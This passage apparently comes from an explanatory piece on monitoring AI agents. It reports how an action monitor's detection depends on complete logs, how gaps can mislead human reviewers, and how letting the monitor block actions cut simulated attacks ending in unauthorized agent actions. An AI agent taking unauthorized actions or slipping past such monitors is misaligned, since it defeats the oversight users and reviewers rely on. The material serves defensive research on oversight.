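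The monitor needs a complete record of the agent's actions. It detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations with a complete record and 51 with a partial one. If it misses that a file contains raw invoice rows, the consequence statement will omit them too, and the screen will mislead the reviewer even though it is clear and well organized.

Nobody has tested how often reviewers would catch such an omission. The four-screen study used only correct statements, and the researchers say the next study should include wrong and incomplete ones. Skitka's students often followed a wrong aid, so there is little reason to expect reviewers to open the log and check a plausible statement.

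Software that can describe a violation can often block it without asking anyone. When the monitor was allowed to block actions, the number of simulated attacks that led to an unauthorized action fell from 52 to 6 of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. People using the best of the four screens approved 24.2% of unsafe requests and refused 14.2% of sound ones. These results aren't directly comparable with the monitor's because the cases differed, and the agents ran on small, older models. The monitor also needs the user's restriction in a form that it can check.

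Hossain and colleagues suggest leaving clear violations to the software and sending the reviewer the cases where the software lacks evidence, with a note on the screen describing what is missing. For the auditor's file, the prompt might show that the monitor couldn't determine where some of the rows came from. The reviewer would then know to open the file before deciding.
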